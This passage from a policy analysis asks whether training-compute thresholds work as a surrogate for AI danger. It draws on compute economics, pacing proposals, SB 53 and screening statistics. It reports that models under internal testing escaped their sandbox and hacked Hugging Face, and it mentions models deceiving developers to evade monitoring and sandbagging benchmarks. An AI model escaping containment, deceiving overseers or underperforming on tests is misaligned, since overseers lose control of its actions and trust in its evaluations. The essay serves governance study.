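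The model assumes that compute is the only input that limits research, which is the point in dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for research compute, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. More research labour can largely make up for missing compute if σ is above 1, but not if it is near 0.

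One version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis gave σ = 2.58 and the other gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second version counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, so research needs more compute as models grow. If labour and compute carry equal weight, a company with ten times as much research labour and the same compute gets 4.6 times as much effective research effort when σ is 2.58, and no more when σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, so the data can't be used to tell which version is right.

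Historical evidence appears to support the view that research can manage with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

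The figures cover only the experiments in published papers, so they leave out failed attempts and many of the later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required also rose about 2.5× a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A limit on research compute might therefore restrict innovation more in future than it would have in the past.

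Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, which is nearly the opposite of Barnett's conclusion, because most of the efficiency gains they reconstructed depend on scale. For example, replacing the LSTM with the Transformer made training about 77 times as efficient with 2017's compute, less than a quarter of the gain they estimate with 2023's compute. Freezing the size of training runs in 2017 would have prevented most of that later increase without stopping anyone's research.

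The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Transformer, the most valuable innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' account, is also one of those in Barnett's catalogue that took little compute to discover, since the original experiments ran on one machine with about a hundredth of the computing speed of eight H100s. Getting its full benefit, however, took a lot of compute.

A cap on individual runs would probably remove some of the 3× but leave much of it. Better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, improved even very small models in Patel and Han's experiments. A cap on runs would also free up chips for experiments, at least at first. To constrain research, a law would have to limit research compute directly.

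AI systems that do research further complicate the effect of limiting training compute, because a company can expand its research labour by running more copies of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. A cap on the size of training runs restricts only training compute.

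### Could a cap increase the danger?

A surrogate paradox would occur if a cap lowered training compute but danger still rose. No one has observed this, so the argument that follows is theoretical.

A paradox is unlikely if the true endpoint is the capability of the best model, because developers already have strong reasons to find better methods and a cap would take away one way to improve. A paradox is easier to imagine if the endpoint is how many developers can build a dangerous model. Barnett thinks strong caps could shift research towards methods that need less compute to discover and are more useful for smaller models. Small developers could then use those methods too.

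Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. The largest developer can already spend that much, while small developers can spend 10^24. Without a cap, the largest runs grow 4× a year and efficiency improves 3× a year. With a cap of 10^25, research shifts to cheap methods, and efficiency improves 10× a year. In both cases everyone learns the methods at once. Two years later:

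| | Largest developer's effective compute | Small developers' effective compute | Who has the dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.4 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^24 | The largest developer |
| Cap at 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^26 | Everyone |

A cap could weaken the best model and still spread the dangerous capability to every small developer, but only if research cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 in two years instead of a factor of 9. The evidence that research needs compute suggests that a cap would instead slow efficiency gains, which would hold back small developers as well.

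Chip export controls are a weak real-world parallel. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* suggests that tighter constraints may have increased the value of models that people can run and adapt locally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the controls may slow the development of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing weights it has already trained. But Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish their weights, and nobody has shown that the controls caused them to publish more.

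### Proposals to pause or pace AI

Several proposals would limit training compute to control capability, not just use it to decide who files reports. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a worldwide "pause button" that would block training above a set amount of compute, partly through limits built into the chips. They call compute an indirect proxy for risk but prefer it to tests for dangerous capabilities, which could miss unknown threats. To keep up with better algorithms, an expert panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a known level of general performance with less compute than before. The threshold would therefore account for efficiency gains only after someone had demonstrated them.

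*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a stricter regime, in which countries ban training above a threshold, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that would weaken the ban. It argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. This fits the growth arithmetic, in which a compute cap alone leaves much of the progress in place. But enforcing research limits is much harder than counting chips. One suggestion is to track researchers and interview them regularly, but this would do little to limit research by AI systems.

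Newer American proposals limit how companies divide their compute. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "pace the frontier". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four options for American law:

1. a temporary pause on more capable models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
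2. a minimum share of compute for outside customers (for example 70%) and for safety work whose code and results the company publishes (25%);
3. a limit on how capable a model companies may use to automate AI research, for example only models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
4. a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would judge.

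The second option leaves 5% of compute for everything else, so experiments have to compete with training runs. This addresses the main weakness of a cap on run size, which is that research can continue and gradually make the cap less effective. Lifland and colleagues also expect American limits to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

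In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how companies could prove compliance. Each company would log and classify all its computing work, then publish the share in each category, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, the share for making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. They admit that the boundary between capability work and other work is hard to define, and that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error is larger than the 5% that Lifland and colleagues' example leaves for unrestricted use.

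A fixed share also becomes a weaker limit as a company's total compute grows. Cutting research and training from 66% to 20% of compute reduces the amount they use 3.3-fold, but if the company's total compute grows 4× a year, that amount is back to its old level after about ten months. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure capability directly and adjust the shares in response. Their plan would use compute to control capability, but would check whether this was working with a measure closer to the true endpoint.

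Politicians have taken up similar ideas. In September, Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a federal bill to ban self-improving AI until safeguards exist. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California gain the power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

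In December, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

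In the research equation, the bill would limit E, the compute used to develop new methods, rather than the size of the final training run. It should slow progress if research depends heavily on compute, and much less if clever researchers, human or artificial, can do without it. The bill would also require monthly reports, verified by independent evaluators, on how much compute goes to safety and how much to capability. If the evaluators also tested the models monthly, researchers could pair each change's effect on compute with its effect on capability and add the pair to a trial-level analysis.

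## What did compute thresholds catch and miss in 2026?

The EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP began in August 2025, and California's law for models above 10^26 FLOP took effect on January 1, 2026, so 2026 was the first full year under both thresholds. In July, two AI models broke into another company's systems, and California's law did not require anyone to report it. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some of the most capable, had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

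### The break-in at Hugging Face

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed-off test environment. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts a few days later. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, and the public learned about the first one because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

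On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to watch for attempts to get past another company's security and reach its confidential information. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents defeating security protocols and apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI. The order set up a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

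### Why California's law did not apply

People involved have given different explanations for why SB 53 did not cover the incident. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left it outside the law, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. OpenAI's request suggests that the problem was the models' stage of development. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could refer to the models' compute or to the seriousness of what they did.

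The wording of the law makes seriousness the best explanation. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
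4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

No deaths or injuries from the break-in were reported, and the harm was far below the scale in the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Only the fourth category might have applied, and only if the models had deceived OpenAI and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Otherwise OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in, even if the two models had been trained with 10^27 FLOP.

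SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, supports this reading. It also had a compute threshold of 10^26, but its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's paper that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. The broader definition might have covered the break-in without any change to the compute threshold.

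SB 53's threshold may also have missed models partway through training, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. But the law does cover unreleased models in another way. According to the National Law Review, large developers must send the state's emergency services office an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The California Legislature exempted these assessments and incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot check what the state has received.

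The compute explanation is the hardest to check. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' compute figures. He may have nonpublic information about the two models, but it is unclear whether they were below 10^26. If they were, the law would have covered them had its threshold been lower, but the break-in still would not have been reportable.

California published its experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Wider reporting would address the narrow definition of an incident, and independent testing would address the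 gap before release. The main recommendations in the summary do not include a new compute threshold.

The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether compute predicts danger. The law applied to OpenAI, the kind of developer it was meant to cover, but missed a serious problem that had not yet hurt anyone. The incident does count against one practical argument for using compute, that regulators can know it early. Knowing early that a training run is large helps little if the important duties don't apply until the model is finished or someone is hurt.

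### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects capability to grow faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not become much larger.

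McCandlish's claim is better evidence than any outside estimate, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used. But it would not be surprising if most of a company's models were below the threshold, since developers usually release small, cheap models alongside their largest one. The important part of the claim is that some of the models below the threshold were at the frontier, and McCandlish did not name them or give a compute total for any model.

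He also did not fully explain how Anthropic counts compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. It is still unclear whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to train a larger model that a smaller one learned from. If Anthropic built a new model by continuing to train an old one, the total would also depend on whether it counted the earlier training, as SB 53 does.

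In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26. Nesov thinks the models below it probably include several versions of Claude Opus, the next size down. Nesov had previously estimated Opus's compute from the prices Anthropic charges and assumptions about its costs. The old estimate had about 650 billion parameters active for each token and 120 training tokens per parameter, while the new one has 450 billion and 60. By the usual formula, these give

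6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The same models exceeded the American threshold on the first estimate but not on the second. Both estimates are guesses, but their disagreement shows that outsiders cannot reliably tell which models the law covers.

Such errors also affect estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers compare two equally capable models released two years apart and find that the newer one took a ninth of the compute, which implies an efficiency gain of 3× a year. If they had overestimated the newer model's compute by a factor of four, it really took a thirty-sixth, and the gain was

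√36 = 6× a year

If outsiders have been overestimating the compute used to train recent Claude models, some published rates of efficiency gain may be too low. A fixed threshold would then become less useful faster than those rates imply.

On the same day, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives trends in the company's pre-training loss, a measure of prediction error, and in its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loss data go back to the first Claude model, from 2023, and include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心. If researchers had also had each model's training compute, they could have measured the individual-level association between compute and capability within one leading developer, without having to compare methods across developers.

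The disclosure also matters for efforts to control capability by limiting compute. backslashN called it bad news for international agreements that depend on finding large clusters of chips. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips for three months. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200, which would be easier to hide. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

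### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. He also said regulators should consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

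David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that developers of much weaker models would have to follow rules meant for the most advanced ones, and that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

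The point about cost is sound. At the chip speed assumed above and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and a run of 10^26 costs about $140 million. If complying with the law cost $1 million per model, it would add 7% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 1% to that of the larger one.

But McCandlish's statement four days later weakened the claim that 10^25 is far below the frontier. If some frontier models used less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The figure of 10^27 may still be right for other companies' models, or for the next generation. Nesov guesses that a model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27.

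Anthropic's proposal is also limited to large developers. If "large" keeps its present meaning of more than $500 million in annual revenue, most of the companies Sacks wants to protect would be exempt. The rest already face a threshold of 10^25 in Europe if they sell their models there. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that applied the lower threshold to all developers.

Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so it can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open letter that accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic could also benefit from telling investors and customers that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But McCandlish said that revealing the information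 hurt the company competitively, and the proposal would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, which makes it seem less likely that the aim is to burden rivals. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm, which makes money when start-ups do well.

On the evidence so far, Anthropic is right that 10^26 has become too high to cover all the frontier models of large developers. Lowering it to 10^25 would fix this only for a while, because better algorithms will keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

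### What the thresholds did cover

California has no public list of frontier models or their developers, so it is only possible to work out roughly what its threshold covers. The estimates given earlier put some well-known models on different sides of the two thresholds:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis for the figure | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | Epoch AI's estimate | No | No |
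| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's speculative estimate | Probably | Probably not |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | Probably, for the leading ones | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's speculative estimate | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 4 × 10^27 | Outside estimate, possibly much too high | Yes | Probably |

The EU's threshold probably covered the leading Claude models that the American one missed, but it would still have missed DeepSeek-V3.2, which performed about as well as Grok 4 on general benchmarks.

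The American threshold looks more useful for identifying companies than for identifying models. A large developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and send the state its assessments of risk from internal use, even if its later models fall below the threshold. OpenAI almost certainly qualifies because of GPT-4.5. Anthropic does too if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable.

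This helps only indirectly with models below the threshold. The framework has to cover only the company's frontier models, and only new frontier models need a transparency report. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, as an analysis by the California State Assembly explains, but only incidents that involve a frontier model. A company that chose to treat all of its leading models the same way would reduce the harm done by a badly placed threshold.

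It is hard to say how much SB 53 added to what the public learned. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos 5.1 in September, but it had published similar documents for its models before the law took effect. Incident reports are confidential. The law also does not require developers to publish training compute, so the public cannot check which models are above the threshold. The two most informative disclosures of the year, OpenAI's about Hugging Face and McCandlish's about compute, were voluntary.

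*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to get evidence about AI risks from the companies that have it, so that lawmakers can write better rules later. It treats which companies to cover as an open question, and urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois will start registering large developers on January 1, 2027, which should at least give their regulators an official list of the companies they cover.

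Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers had also worried that companies would deliberately stay just below 10^26. The Claude figures do not show that this happened, and Anthropic had asked for a lower threshold six months before its disclosure. But outsiders cannot rule it out for other developers without seeing their compute totals.

### Forecasts of how many models would cross

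In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would be above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030.

For the lower threshold, the best available comparison is Epoch AI's count of 33 models by June 2025. The first was GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the average was about 1.2 new models a month. At a constant pace, there would be

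33 + 42 × 1.2 ≈ 84

by the end of 2028, which is below Kumar and Manning's range. Their forecast requires the pace to increase, which is reasonable because chips get cheaper and more companies can afford large runs. The count from mid-2025 is too early to test it.

There appears to be no reliable public count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, so it is unclear whether Epoch AI's projection of ten was right. Outside counts rely on estimates of compute, and McCandlish's statement suggests those estimates have been too high for Claude. If Nesov's new figures are right, a list based on the old ones would have wrongly placed several Opus models above the threshold.

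A correct count would also not measure how many models are dangerous. The forecasts extend trends in spending and hardware to predict the number of very large training runs. If better algorithms let companies reach the frontier with smaller runs, fewer models than expected will cross 10^26, and a regulator who judged the danger by the count would underestimate how fast it was growing.

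## Does a first filter have to be a valid surrogate, and what could replace it?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of the evidence against compute as a surrogate and still reasonably argue that a threshold only decides which models get a closer look. Many countries similarly invite everyone over a certain age for a bowel-cancer test. Age only has to pick out the people worth testing, so it can be useful even though doctors can't prevent cancer by changing it.

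If regulators use compute as a first filter, it is a screening test and does not have to meet Prentice's fourth criterion. It has to flag most dangerous models without flagging too many harmless ones. But it has to keep doing so as developers change their methods, and those changes are the main reason compute fails the fourth criterion.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler think compute should mostly trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government and testing the model, because it is a crude guide to risk. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. For example, a developer might have to guard a large model's weights as a precaution, but could relax the protection if tests showed that the model was harmless. Other regulators already work in two stages. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether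 a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

Transformer adds that without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and many start-ups could not afford to. Testers are also short of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a frontier model and often get only days.

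Governor Newsom requested an expert report on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised against using compute alone, because it has limited power to predict risk. It added that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter.

This defence fits European law better than Californian law, because European law lets developers rebut the presumption of systemic risk and Californian law has no such step. California enacted SB 53 three months after the experts' report, and the law uses compute as its only test of whether a foundation model counts as a frontier model.

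### How to judge a filter

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 168 | 170 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that the threshold flags, here 8/10 or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless models that it does not flag, 168/190 or 88%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, 8/30 or 27%.

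A predictive value of 27% would be far too low for banning models but is acceptable for deciding which ones to test. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a filter's quality. This threshold classifies 176 of the 200 models correctly, or 88%, while a rule that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly but miss every dangerous model.

Now suppose training becomes efficient enough that developers can build four of the eight flagged dangerous models without crossing the compute threshold. Sensitivity falls to 40%. Specificity stays at 88% because nothing has changed for the harmless models. The predictive value falls to 4/26, or 15%.

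A good second test does not solve this problem. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones. Before the efficiency gain, it would find about seven dangerous models among the 30 flagged and raise about one false alarm. Afterwards, it would find between three and four dangerous models. Even a perfect second test would find only four, because the first filter would miss the other six.

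Because the regulator tests only flagged models, it would see the number of dangerous ones fall from eight to four and might also wrongly conclude that AI was becoming safer. Transformer suggested in 2024 that regulators could raise the threshold if tests above it found nothing dangerous. That was reasonable when the largest models were also the most capable, but in this example it would move the threshold in the wrong direction.

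Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. If only patients who screen positive get the definitive test, nobody learns how many cases the screening missed. The remedy is to also test some patients who screened negative. But a random sample may not be enough. A regulator that tested 40 of the 174 unflagged models at random would have about a 20% chance of finding none of the six dangerous ones. Testing the 40 with the highest general benchmark scores would probably work better, though it could miss a specialised biological model.

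Whether to lower the threshold depends on how much it costs to test each flagged model. Suppose a lower threshold would flag 80 models, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. That would mean 54 more tests to catch five more dangerous models, or about $11 million per additional dangerous model if each test costs $1 million. SB 53 counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, so the tests would be worth their cost if catching a dangerous model lowered its chance of causing $1 billion in damage by a little over one percentage point. If each test cost $10 million, the reduction would have to be about 11 points. This is why Heim and Koessler think stricter duties should come with higher thresholds.

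### Is the relationship too unstable for a fixed threshold?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed compute threshold to track. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed the older 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

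These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the problem because they count parameters instead of compute. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon, the weaker model, had 22 times as many parameters as Llama but used only about five times as much compute, which is still a large gap.

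Hooker contrasts compute with measurements such as birth weight, for which doctors have used fixed cut-offs for decades. Those measurements roughly follow a bell curve that hardly changes over time, while compute is heavily skewed and its distribution changes every year. The skew matters less than Hooker suggests, because the amount of HIV in patients' blood is also heavily skewed and doctors use cut-offs for it without much trouble. A cut-off stops working when the same measurement no longer indicates the same risk, and better algorithms, longer reasoning and distillation have this effect on compute.

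Heim and Koessler expected the relationship to weaken gradually, leaving time for updates. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than current models justify, to allow for later post-training improvements. But better algorithms alone would use up that margin in about two years if efficiency triples each year, and in one year at Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year. About three years after the US government first set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic disclosed that some frontier models had used less, which also supports Hooker's view that the relationship is changing quickly. A threshold low enough to allow for such changes could still rule out most small models, so compute may still be useful as a filter.

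### What else could trigger a closer look?

A replacement should ideally be available before training, hard to game, cheap to measure and close to dangerous capability. No candidate does well on all four:

| Trigger | Known before training? | Hard to game? | Cheap? | Close to dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Fairly | Yes | No, and less so each year |
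| Threshold that falls as efficiency improves | Yes | Fairly | Yes, but the right rate is uncertain | Somewhat |
| Threshold tied to the largest training run | Only if the largest run is known | Less so | Yes | No |
| Capability index | Only as a forecast | No | Fairly | Somewhat |
| Direct tests of dangerous capability | No | Partly | No | Closest available |
| Developer's revenue or AI spending | Yes | Fairly | Yes | No |
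| Either compute or capability | Partly | More than either alone | Fairly | Somewhat |

The smallest change is to lower the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler point out that it needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves, and perhaps more slowly, because society may also get better at defending itself. Regulators could also set the threshold in effective compute, but Heim and Koessler advise against this for now because researchers do not agree on which performance measure to use or when in a model's development to apply it.

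Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. In 2026 this might have worked no better than the American threshold. David Sacks's figure for leading models is about 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs used that much, the threshold would have been 10^26 FLOP, and the same frontier Claude models would not have been covered. A company could also exempt its competitors, and most of its own models, by training one enormous model.

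Hooker would instead rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. The cut-off would move with the models, much as the EU's threshold for risk of poverty, 60% of median income, moves with incomes. Regulators would have a predictable workload, and the rule would cover models already in use. But examining a fixed share limits sensitivity as dangerous models become more common. In the example with 200 models, the top 10% is 20 models, so if 30 were dangerous, even a perfect ranking would catch only two thirds of them. Developers also could not know before training how their model would rank.

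An index of general capability would correct some obvious errors of a compute threshold. A threshold of 140 on Epoch AI's index would flag DeepSeek-V3.2, which the EU's compute threshold seems to miss, and would leave out the much weaker GPT-4. But the index is easier to game than compute, because a developer could make a model do badly on the benchmarks while keeping the skills those benchmarks are meant to measure.

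Direct tests are closest to the outcome, but they come late and cost the most. Heim and Koessler think compute is easier to verify than test results, since cloud companies can confirm it. Bommasani and colleagues reply that outsiders can repeat a capability test, while checking compute may require monitoring a developer's chips. Which is easier depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, only the cloud company may have anything to check, but afterwards many people can test the model.

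Without verification, companies may decide for themselves that a law does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that left this decision to the companies it was meant to regulate, and few showed any sign of complying. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that regulators cannot independently check whether developers have disclosed every relevant compute run or split a run across reporting boundaries.

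Rules based on a developer's size are simple and can cover everything a company builds, including models it never releases. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of size such as headcount, because small companies like DeepSeek can build influential models, while a huge retailer may only be experimenting with AI. Measuring size by spending on AI research and training would avoid capturing the retailer. Developers would also find it harder to escape the rule by making one model more efficient, since spending on the experiments behind the improvement would count too. But the rule would miss a newcomer that cheaply distilled someone else's model.

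### Combining triggers

How a law combines triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. Suppose a compute threshold catches 40% of dangerous models, a capability index catches 70%, and their misses are unrelated. A rule that flags a model if it exceeds either threshold catches

1 − (0.6 × 0.3) = 82%

of dangerous models. A rule that requires both catches 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. The first rule also flags more harmless models. In practice the misses would overlap, since a small biological model could escape both, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

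SB 53's heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue, and New York's original act also set a minimum for spending. Adding such requirements spares small companies but can only lower the filter's sensitivity. According to Transformer, some versions of SB 1047 would instead have widened coverage to include models below the compute threshold whose capabilities were similar to those of models above it.

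The EU comes closest to an "either" rule, because the Commission can also designate models below its threshold. The criteria include a model's test results, training data and number of users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to such models. The EU can therefore catch some dangerous models that the threshold misses, provided that somebody tests them.

### Why several measures can succeed where one fails

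Economists face a similar problem when they want to know how a job-training programme affects earnings many years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the later outcome:

surrogate index = E(Y | S₁, S₂, ..., S_k, X)

Here E is the average, Y is the later outcome, S₁ to S_k are the early measurements, and X is the set of characteristics people had before the programme. Researchers estimate the index from older records that contain both the early measurements and the outcome, then apply it to a new trial that has only the early measurements.

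Suppose a trial finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 point higher. The predicted effect of smaller classes on graduation is

(4 × 0.5) + (2 × 1) = 4 percentage points

An education programme might raise earnings by improving mathematical, language and social skills. A mathematics test measures only the first of these, so a programme that mainly improved social skills would seem ineffective. Good measures of all three may cover every way the programme affects earnings, and together they can then be a valid surrogate even though no single measure is.

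In AI, training compute measures the size of the training run. A general benchmark can detect gains from better algorithms and distillation, and a test with a large token budget can detect gains from longer reasoning. Biology and cybersecurity tests can show the effects of filtering the training data. An index combining these measures would be much more likely than compute alone to meet the fourth criterion, though most of it would be available only after training.

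Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment in California. They used employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters to predict effects over nine years in Riverside, and their predictions were close to the actual effects. In another test, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index recovered a business policy's effect on revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing one.

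The method needs three assumptions. Researchers must be able to compare treated and untreated people fairly, as in a randomised trial. The early measurements must together meet Prentice's fourth criterion:

f(Y | S₁, ..., S_k, X, Z) = f(Y | S₁, ..., S_k, X)

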